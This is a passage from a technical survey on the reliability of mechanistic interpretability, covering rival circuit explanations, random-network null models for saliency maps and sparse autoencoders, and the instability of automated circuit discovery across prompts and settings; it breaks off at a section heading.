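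A good explanation saves computation because it shows which inputs the program can treat alike. In Wu and colleagues' account, the idealised network has the same margin for every pair, so one run finds it. The full calculation scales with the square of the group's size, while checking every input scales with the cube. On S5, the full calculation took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 seconds for the exhaustive check.

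Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5. Their explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, but the average guarantee was only 50.4% because it was 0% for about half. They inspected the failures and found that the explanation didn't fit 45 networks. In some of these, the direction $a$ varied between neurons, while others lacked some of the pairs of corners. The average guarantee for the other 55 networks was 91.7%.

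All 100 networks had both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern, so looking for either would not have revealed the difference. The failed proofs revealed it, which is good evidence that the method can find gaps in an explanation.

The coset explanation gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. Although a high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, a low one may reflect a poor proof. Wu and colleagues had to turn another team's informal account into a proof, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too strict. The coset explanation doesn't mention the original network's bias term, so they also trained networks without one, but the guarantee was still 0%.

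Compact proofs have so far worked only on very small networks. Gross and colleagues identify a major obstacle, which is that small errors with no pattern accumulate and the proof must allow for their worst combination. Even a high guarantee doesn't show that an explanation is the only good one, because another idealised network might give one just as high.

### Counting the explanations that pass

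In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated how many explanations can pass the usual tests. They borrowed the term "identifiable" from statistics, where a parameter is identifiable if the data can determine its value uniquely under the model's assumptions. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria. They treated two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

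Counting the candidates required networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They first ran every possible circuit as a separate network, with the rest of the original network deleted, and 85 gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in those 85 circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

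They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. There are 56 ways to build XOR from AND, OR and NOT within the depth they allowed. They tested only two of these algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the neurons with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

More than one interpretation can fit the same neuron. Suppose a neuron's value is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one input is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if the researcher counts any value above 0.5 as "on", but an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5.

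The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation by the first method, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match by the second. These figures leave out networks for which a method found no explanation.

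They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, which had only three neurons each, contained 3,209 perfect circuits. Each of these forms a perfect circuit for the whole network when joined to all the earlier layers, so the whole network has at least as many.

These counts probably overstate the number of different mechanisms. A circuit only had to give the right answers, so a working circuit with a useless neuron added could count as a new one. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from random noise, which leaves few chances for a wrong explanation to fail. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may be different, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. Circuits found in language models vary with the analyst's choices, although that alone doesn't show that several explanations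 are equally good.

### Replies to the problem of rival explanations

A stricter criterion might remove many of the rivals. The minimality test of Wang and colleagues would reject many padded circuits. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify whatever it leaves out. They doubt that simplicity alone is enough, because using it as the criterion would mean rejecting a completely different explanation for having one extra neuron. Simplicity also didn't single out one explanation in their experiments.

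Training networks on more demanding behaviour may also reduce the number of rival explanations. In networks trained on logic gates, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates computed at once rose from one to four, but it didn't fall significantly after that.

Some rival explanations may also describe the same mechanism at different levels. This was partly true of the group networks, where both patterns followed from the same formula. It may be true of some of the XOR interpretations, because the neuron in the invented example counts its active inputs, and "OR" and "AND" each describe part of that count. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by holding the level of description fixed. A difference in level also can't reconcile explanations that place an algorithm in different neurons.

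Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, accept that an interpretation depends on the level of description. They ask only whether two models share an interpretation, whatever it is. To test this, they make variants of each model by changing components that don't affect its behaviour. If a model's internal activations are at least as similar to the other model's as to those of its own variants, the two models probably share an interpretation.

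Sun and Toneva checked the method on six hand-written algorithms that test whether ten numbers are a reordering of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers and two count them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, although all the models had nearly the same outputs. Internal activations can therefore separate algorithms that behavioural tests can't. However, the method doesn't identify the algorithm, and it needs a reliable list of irrelevant components. For the indirect object task, Sun and Toneva took that list from published circuits, so mistakes in those circuits could affect their results.

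Another possible reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Méloux and colleagues give the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different quantities but make the same predictions. They also see this view in the dispute over DAS, whose developers argued that its explanations still let researchers predict and control a model.

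Whether this is enough depends on what the explanation is for. Any of the 45,543 interpretations will correctly predict the XOR network's output. But an engineer who wants to disable a behaviour has to choose which neurons to remove, and explanations that place the algorithm in different neurons would lead the engineer to remove different ones.

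## Explanations found in randomly initialised networks

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis then found voxels (small blocks of the scanned brain) whose signal seemed to predict the emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on similar results in AI research, traces the error to a missing correction for multiple comparisons.

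The analysis tested each voxel separately. If 10,000 voxels contain only noise and each has a 5% chance of passing, about 500 will pass (these figures are invented). Once the analysis corrects for the number of tests, as Asiaee recommends for circuits, the salmon's apparent response disappears.

The salmon was a null model, because nothing the analysis found in it could be a response to the photographs. Wu and colleagues also used a null model, networks trained on addition modulo 53, to check the evidence for the coset algorithm. Most claims about neural networks can be tested against a simpler null model, a copy of the network with random weights. The copy has learned nothing, so any learned mechanism that a method finds in it is a false positive.

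### Saliency maps

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced this control for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map marks the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. For a linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, a map based on gradients is the pair of weights, so changing the weights changes the map. Adebayo and colleagues checked whether this also holds for deep networks. They randomised all the weights at once, layer by layer starting with the deepest, or in a single layer, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they compared maps from a normally trained network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

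According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that depended on neither the network's weights nor its training data. Such a map can still look convincing if it traces the edges in the picture, because people expect an object's outline to matter.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) retested guided backpropagation on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. The method highlighted the right object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. Failing the test on one set of images therefore doesn't prove that a method ignores what the network learned.

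Passing a randomisation test is also weak evidence that an explanation is correct, because an explanation map can change with the weights and still be wrong for both the trained and the randomised model. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) treats such a change as a sign that its maps show what the model uses.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder is a learned dictionary that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features:

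$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $z_j$ is how strongly the feature is active, which is zero for nearly all features on any one input. An encoder calculates the $z_j$, and a decoder stores the directions. Researchers give the dictionary many more features than the activation has dimensions because they suspect that networks represent more concepts in a layer than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Some circuits use these features as components instead of heads and layers.

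A dictionary can contain tens of thousands of features, so researchers use language models to describe the features and grade the descriptions. One model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a description. A model is then given this description and new passages with some tokens marked, and judges whether the feature is active on the marked tokens. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing scores 0.5.

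Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained dictionaries on each ordinary model and on three random versions of it. The first version had the model's weights from before training. In the second, they replaced the trained weights in each matrix with random noise that had the same mean and variance. The third was the same as the second except that it kept the trained token embeddings. As a control, they also ran the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with a new random vector every time the token occurred.

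In the largest model, the score curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to guessing. The dictionaries also reconstructed activations about as accurately for the random versions as for the trained model. In the smallest models, the description scores of the trained and random versions were further apart. Training some of the dictionaries on ten times as much text gave similar results.

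The description score also did not reflect dictionary quality. In Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues compared their usual dictionary, which has 64 features per dimension and 32 active at a time, with one that has 2 per dimension and 4 active. One dictionary reconstructed the activations clearly better than the other, yet their features had similar description scores.

The features themselves did differ between trained and random networks. In the untrained version of Pythia-6.9B, one feature was active on the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, simulators or running shoes. To measure how common such features are, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens,

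$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of its activation that falls on token $t$. The entropy is zero if the feature is active on only one token. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but it was generally lower in the random ones and didn't rise. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

The study first appeared as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new title fits its evidence better. Heap and colleagues leave open whether dictionaries find something extra in trained models. They also accept that a random network performs a simple computation, which a dictionary might describe correctly. The high scores would then be accurate, but they wouldn't be evidence that the network had learned anything.

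Two earlier results were more favourable to the scores. Bricken and colleagues found that description scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and Karvonen and colleagues found that dictionaries extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because its concepts are naturally sparse. A word like "serendipitous" is rare, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be. Their own evidence comes from one family of models.

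### Why a random network is not empty

Even with random embeddings, a token starts from the same vector each time it occurs, and the residual stream carries this vector to the last layer. A dictionary can therefore find a feature for "trainers" at any depth of a random network. The control uses a different vector for each occurrence, which explains why its scores are near chance.

Random layers can also preserve sparse structure. Suppose an activation is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists the few active features and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

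$$Wx = (WD)z$$

which has the same active features in new directions. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that a random two-layer MLP could even make its input look sparser. They leave open whether random transformers mostly preserve structure in the text or add structure of their own.

Trained embeddings contain much more information. *The Dead Salmons* includes an experiment on Pythia-160M in which a linear probe, a simple model trained to read a property from activations, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The probe explained about 45% of the variance from the embeddings alone, and still explained about 38% after the embeddings had passed through layers with random weights. With trained layers, its predictions were slightly better than from the embeddings, and by the end of the model they were clearly better than with random layers. A researcher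 who compared the trained model only with guessing would have credited its layers with information that was mostly in the embeddings already.

### Random dictionaries

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model and trained the dictionary normally. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues instead kept the trained language model and randomised part of the dictionary. This tests whether a good score depends on what the dictionary learned.

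They made three random baselines. In the first, they froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values, and in the second, they froze the encoder's. In the third, they trained the decoder but made each direction keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. They compared the baselines with fully trained dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google.

The third baseline came close to full training. It explained 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for full training, and its descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90. It did at least as well as full training at editing facts, a test in which changing "Paris is in France" to "Paris is in Japan" should leave the language of Paris unchanged.

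However, this baseline is only partly random. A direction held to a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start can still turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature that was at right angles to that start. The encoder could also learn.

The strictly frozen baselines did worse on most measures. They explained only 58% and 60% of the variance, and they scored about 0.6 on fact editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. Only about 30% of the features with a frozen encoder had a description score above 0.7. The exception was a test of whether a single feature can identify a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. The frozen decoder matched full training at 0.70 and the frozen encoder scored 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that some of the tens of thousands of features will match a concept by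 chance, the same problem as in the salmon study.

The single-feature test barely detects whether the decoder learned anything, but the reconstruction and editing scores do detect a lack of learning when the decoder is completely frozen.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested four types of dictionary on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. This is more direct evidence than the random baselines provide that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well while learning the wrong features. However, the artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those in a real model.

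### Alignment maps that can fit any algorithm

Interventions don't avoid the problem by themselves. Distributed alignment search uses a rotation, which is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if it can be any reversible function. They proved that a perfect map exists between a network and any algorithm for its task under five conditions:

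1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has room to hold the algorithm's variables in separate places and in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second condition means that an activation identifies its input. A flexible enough map can therefore compute the algorithm's intermediate values from the activation, even if the network never does. The third condition guarantees that some activation gives the answer the algorithm predicts after the swap, and the map can supply that activation, so the map itself carries out the algorithm. The guarantee covers only swaps of values that real inputs can produce, which are the swaps researchers normally make.

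The fifth condition excludes networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons* says that Sutter and colleagues proved their result for random networks, but their evidence for those networks comes from experiments. The experiments used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the indirect object task. The algorithm they tested had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or the second person named. With a map made from a reversible neural network, interchange accuracy (the share of swaps that give the predicted answer) was 100% on random models of every size. The map also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which can't do the task.

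The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map was nearly 100% accurate before training started and at almost every point during it. Linear maps approached 100% only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task.

Using only linear maps therefore restores much of the difference between a model that can do the task and one that can't. But this restriction assumes that the network stores the variable linearly, and there is evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task too. Sutter and colleagues see this restored difference as an intuitive reason to favour linear maps, but they can't justify that choice formally.

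Allowing only linear maps also affects conclusions about where a network holds its intermediate results. In a small network trained to compare two pairs of inputs, linear maps suggested that these results became hard to find in the third layer, but flexible maps found them almost perfectly in every layer. Flexible maps also scored over 80% in an untrained network, although chance alone gives a fairly high score because the task has only two possible answers.

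The proof guarantees that a map exists, but a researcher may not be able to learn it from a limited sample. In the same small network, even the flexible map reached only about 50% accuracy for an algorithm that begins by copying the first input, probably because the map was too small. On the indirect object task, the 100% accuracy came from new sentences that could reuse names from training. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from training. A researcher can therefore rule out some maps by testing on new names, without assuming that the network stores anything linearly.

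### Testing a result against null models

*The Dead Salmons* (December 2025, since revised) distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail. Estimation error means the result is unstable across samples or settings, or lacks a needed correction, such as one for multiple comparisons. Misspecification means even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. Non-identifiability means several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as with the XOR network of Méloux and colleagues. In the fourth case, the researcher measures one thing but makes a claim about another, for example by reading a concept from activations and concluding that the network computes it.

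The paper illustrates the first and last with a randomly initialised copy of BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations for each sentence. Several directions in these activations correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, though the correlations would probably not be significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. But a probe trained on the activations predicted the sentiment better than chance, because even random layers pass on information about which words a sentence contains.

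The proposed remedy is to compare the result with null models instead of with guessing:

1. The researcher chooses a score, such as the accuracy of a probe, and calculates it for the trained network.
2. The researcher makes $B$ null models, for instance by randomising the weights $B$ times, and runs the entire method on each.
3. The p-value, which is small if null models rarely score as well, is

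$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null models that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 null models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100, it is about 0.0099.

The researchers ran this test on the trained BERT with 100 random copies. Probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers. Where probes did not beat those on the random copies, their accuracy isn't evidence that training put the information in that layer, though the layer may still contain it.

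The test needs a correction for multiple comparisons if the researcher applies it to many layers. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers, so dividing 0.05 by 12 gives a threshold of about 0.0042. One hundred null models are too few to give a p-value that low, and the researcher would need at least 239.

### Which null model answers which question

*The Dead Salmons* lists several null models besides full randomisation. They differ in what they leave intact, so beating one doesn't imply beating another.

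| Null model | What stays the same | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights randomised | Architecture and input text | Would the method report this in a network that had learned nothing? |
| All weights except the embeddings randomised | Also the trained embeddings | Did the layers add anything to what the embeddings contain? |
| One layer randomised | Every other layer | Does the result depend on what this layer learned? |
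| Activations rotated at random | Distances and angles between activations | Does the result depend on particular neurons or directions? |
| Early checkpoint | Architecture and some of the training | Was the result there before the model could do the task? |
| Shuffled labels | The whole network | Could the method fit arbitrary labels equally well? |

Some of these comparisons are easy to misread. Randomising one layer gives the later layers unfamiliar input, which may be enough to make a result disappear. Zero ablation can exaggerate a component's importance for the same reason. A rotation is an informative control when the claim concerns a specific neuron or a direction that later layers read, but it is useless for an ordinary linear probe, which can learn the rotated direction. Random weights can also differ from trained ones in size. In Heap and colleagues' larger models, random weights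 with the same means and variances as the trained weights resembled the trained model more closely than the original starting weights did, so they were the stricter control.

Several of these controls need no retraining and take about as much compute as running the model once. Controls for sparse autoencoders take more, because the researcher has to train a new dictionary on every null model. Each dictionary in Korznikov and colleagues' study took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so 20 null models would take about 240 hours.

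For circuits, *The Dead Salmons* suggests using fidelity to the model's behaviour as the score, but a random network has no behaviour worth reproducing. It has no consistent preference for "Mary" over "John", so its average logit difference $F(M)$ is close to zero and the ratio $F(C)/F(M)$ means little. A better null is a trained network that performs well by another mechanism, like the ones that add modulo 53, or a random circuit inside the trained model, like those of Shi and colleagues.

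## How discovered circuits change with the analyst's choices

Miller and colleagues showed that the score of one published circuit depends on how the researcher tests it. Wang and colleagues had traced that circuit by hand. Because tracing by hand is slow, other researchers have developed discovery methods, which are algorithms that select a circuit automatically. The settings of these algorithms affect which components the circuit includes, as well as how it scores.

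### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). The researcher still chooses the behaviour, the clean and corrupted prompts, the metric and how finely to divide the model. ACDC then does the patching:

1. It starts with the whole graph $G$ as the circuit $H$ and visits the nodes in order, from the output back to the input.
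2. At each node, it takes one incoming edge $e$ and replaces the value on that edge with its value on the corrupted prompt. Edges that it has already removed keep their corrupted values.
3. It compares the circuit's predictions with the full model's using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.
4. It removes the edge for good if the divergence rises by less than a threshold $\tau$:

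$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

The order in which ACDC tests edges can change the circuit it finds. Suppose either of two edges can carry a signal alone. If ACDC tests the first edge before the second, it removes the first, because the signal still gets through the second. The second edge is then necessary, so it stays. In the opposite order, ACDC would keep the first edge and remove the second. Both circuits work, but they carry the signal through different edges. Conmy and colleagues treat the order as a setting and report one case in which it affected their results.

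ACDC's threshold applies to each removal separately, so small losses can add up. In a hypothetical case, a thousand removals that each raise the KL divergence by 0.0005 would raise it by 0.5 in total. Conmy and colleagues found that the methods they tested were very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts, and that the best metric varied by task. ACDC did well on the docstring task with that task's own metric, but it did worse on indirect object identification with the logit difference than with the KL divergence.

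### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC has to run the model again for each edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all the edges together. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, start from the exact effect of an edge $e$ on one pair of prompts:

$$S(e) = L\big(x, M_e(x_{\text{corr}})\big) - L\big(x, M_e(x)\big)$$

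Here $M_e(x)$ is the value that the edge carries on the clean prompt $x$, $x_{\text{corr}}$ is the corrupted prompt, and $L$ is the metric, such as the logit difference. This is the change that ordinary patching measures. EAP replaces it with a straight-line estimate:

$$S_{\text{EAP}}(e) = \big(M_e(x_{\text{corr}}) - M_e(x)\big) \cdot \nabla L(x)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(x)$ is the rate at which the metric changes when the edge's value changes slightly. A single backward pass gives the gradients for every edge. The researcher then averages each edge's score over the prompts and keeps the highest-scoring edges.

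The estimate is poor when the metric doesn't change at a steady rate. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) therefore averages the gradient at $m$ points $z_1, \dots, z_m$ spaced between the clean and corrupted inputs:

$$S_{\text{EAP-IG}}(e) = \big(M_e(x_{\text{corr}}) - M_e(x)\big) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla L(z_k)$$

Suppose the metric rises one for one with an edge's value until the value reaches 1, then stays flat. If the value is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching the edge lowers the metric by 1.

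| Method | Values at which it takes the gradient | Average gradient | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | None | None | −1 |
| EAP | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG, three points | 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 | 1/3 | −1 |
| Average of the two ends | 3, 0 | 1/2 | −1.5 |

EAP misses the edge because the metric is flat at the clean value. Méloux and colleagues tested all three approximations, along with a version of EAP-IG that interpolates between clean and corrupted activations instead of inputs.

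These methods also score each edge with the rest of the model intact, so if either of two edges can carry a signal alone, they may drop both, whereas ACDC would keep one.

### Running discovery again on resampled prompts

A discovered circuit is an estimate from a sample of prompts. To study how much the circuit would change with another sample, Méloux and colleagues first computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt for two tasks, indirect object identification and greater-than. An edge's effect often had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. When they approximated the effects with EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise.

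An edge's average score can be reliable even when its score varies widely between prompts. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts reduces the standard error to a tenth of the mean. But the method has to keep or drop each edge at a cut-off, and when edges near the cut-off have nearly equal averages, a small change in the prompts can change which ones it keeps.

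To measure the effect on whole circuits, they used the bootstrap. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original set, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, and reran discovery on each. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrases. The table averages the results over GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. The third column gives the number of edges that two 100-edge circuits with that Jaccard overlap would share.

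| What changed | Mean Jaccard overlap | Shared edges out of 100 | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 72 | 44% |
| Newly generated prompts | 0.790 | 88 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 89 | 15% |

Méloux and colleagues infer that the general mechanism is more robust to rewording than the individual edges are to sampling noise. But the order of the first two rows is odd, because fresh samples should vary about as much as bootstrap samples of the same size. The paraphrasing experiment also left out one of the three tasks, subject-verb agreement, so the rows don't all cover the same tasks. The bootstrap figure therefore supports the claim that circuits are unstable more strongly than the differences between rows support an explanation of why.

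The method's settings also changed the circuit. The researchers ran seven versions of EAP on the instruction-tuned Llama model, using the same data, and compared each circuit with the median circuit of the seven. The lowest overlaps were 0.086 on greater-than and 0.071 on indirect object identification, so low that the paper describes the circuits as almost disjoint.

These circuits were tiny, however. The first comparison is between circuits of 10 and 28 edges, which shared three edges and could not have had an overlap above 0.36. The second is between circuits of 9 and 6 edges, which shared one. All seven indirect object circuits also disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so the low overlap on that task is between circuits that don't explain the model well.

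Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. The average of 0.561 is well below that. A circuit whose core edges stay the same while its peripheral edges change could also fail, because Jaccard overlap counts every edge equally. Méloux and colleagues also point out that instability can come from small samples or poor approximations, so it doesn't prove that several explanations fit equally well, as they do in the XOR network.

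### From a circuit to a compliance document

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation covering, among other things, "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" (Annex IV). Article 86 gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to a meaningful explanation. Neither provision requires circuits, but Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, considers mechanistic interpretability the obvious source of such evidence and asks whether two competent analysts using the same tool on the same system would file compatible statements.

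The study used GPT-2 small and the indirect object task. Mahale pre-registered the analysis, which means fixing the plan and the criteria for success before running the main experiment. The plan combined seven choices, with every option taken from a published implementation:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Discovery objective | 7 |
| Ablation method | 7 |
| Kind of corrupted prompt | 4 |
| Evaluation metric | 4 |
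| Threshold for circuit size | 3 |
| Prompt variant | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

Two of the ablation methods don't use corrupted prompts, so only 18,480 combinations of choices, called specifications, were valid. One discovery objective crashed in every run, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold rule, so the results come from the other 7,561.

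A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about where most of it lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed). The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the specifications, and the next, "late layers, sparse", from 28.5%. The flip rate is the probability that two specifications give different statements:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N - 1)}$$

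where $n_c$ is the number of specifications that give statement $c$ and $N$ is the total. If six of ten specifications gave one statement and four gave another, 24 of the 45 pairs would differ, a flip rate of 53%.

Mahale found a flip rate of 73.2%, compared with a maximum of about 89% for nine statements. Standardising the evaluation metric would reduce the rate to 59.4%, while standardising any other single choice would leave it above 70%. Under the proposed rule, a provider may file a statement only if a large enough share of the defensible specifications agree on it. The most lenient version requires 80%, almost twice the share that agreed on the leading statement.

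Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell to 27.1%, which better measures whether analysts would disagree about where the behaviour occurs. Random circuits of the same sizes had a flip rate of 38.2%, so the discovery methods beat chance only modestly. All circuits with 5,000 or more edges led to the same statement.

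Size also affects the median overlap between pairs of circuits, which is 4%. If a circuit of 10 edges lies entirely inside one of 10,000, their Jaccard overlap is 0.1%. Given the sizes Mahale lists, about 47% of pairs could not have overlapped by more than 4%, even if the smaller circuit lay entirely inside the larger one. The median therefore mostly reflects the mixture of sizes, so it isn't good evidence that the methods choose different edges when they aim for circuits of similar size.

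The study is a preprint by a single author and covers one model and one task. The rule discarded 52% of the specifications that ran. It rejected 78% of the circuits scored by sufficiency but almost none of those scored by comprehensiveness, which measures how much the output changes when the circuit is removed. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for over half of the remaining specifications instead of the planned quarter. Mahale had registered a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the preprint appeared in August 2026.

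### Whether different circuits are different mechanisms

Disagreement between circuits matters less if the circuits are interchangeable versions of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) present evidence that they sometimes are. They used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then some unrelated words, then "A B C", and has to predict "D". They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data and ran ACDC on each band and on a mixture of all four. With three sets of prompts for each of these five conditions, and five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they obtained 75 circuits.

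Circuits from different word-frequency bands had average overlaps of 0.366 to 0.763, depending on the model. Circuits from two sets of prompts in the same band overlapped only slightly more, at 0.385 to 0.795, so the differences between bands are weak evidence that the models process rare and common words differently.

Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences affect what the circuits do:

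1. They took the edges that appeared in the circuits for all five conditions as a shared core.
2. To this core they added the edges that ACDC had selected for only one band, such as the rarest words.
3. They measured how much these edges improved accuracy on that band and on the other conditions.

If the added edges did something specific to rare words, they should help much less on other bands. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on other bands. Across the five models, the average gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band.

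Repeated runs on the same band gave a similar result. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for a band, but each circuit was about as accurate on the other sets of prompts as on its own. The researchers attribute this to redundancy. When several routes can carry the same signal, small differences in the prompts determine which one ACDC keeps.

They also checked that their tests could detect two mechanisms where two exist. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79, while circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

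This is good evidence that different edges need not mean different mechanisms, but it doesn't show that the same is true of Mahale's circuits, because Makou and colleagues varied the words while keeping the discovery settings fixed, and they chose a task that requires only one rule. Equally accurate circuits can also perform different computations, as the rival XOR explanations showed. Transfer was also incomplete. In the largest model, circuits found on the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common ones, but circuits found on the common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the circuits for common words.

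Mahale answers the objection by checking whether circuits succeed and fail on the same prompts. On average, two circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts, in the sense that both were right or both were wrong. Cohen's kappa corrects this for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

Kappa is 1 when two circuits agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than two unrelated circuits with the same accuracies would. Here it was 0.015 overall and never above 0.047 at any circuit size, so Mahale concludes that the circuits aren't interchangeable.

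A low kappa is weak evidence of different mechanisms, though. Average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size. If an answer counts as right when the circuit prefers the correct name to the wrong one, the least accurate circuits were close to chance, and the errors of two such circuits would be mostly unrelated whatever the model does. The most accurate circuits make few errors, and two versions of one mechanism could easily make them on different prompts.

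The copying circuits may have the same property. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts. Unrelated circuits with the average accuracies that Makou and colleagues report would agree on roughly 79% to 92%. Circuits can therefore pass the transfer test and still have a kappa near zero. Running the transfer test on accurate circuits from Mahale's grid would test this more directly.

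Even if there is only one mechanism, a regulator who reads "early layers" in one filing and "late layers" in another doesn't know which part of the model to examine.

### What a stability certificate covers

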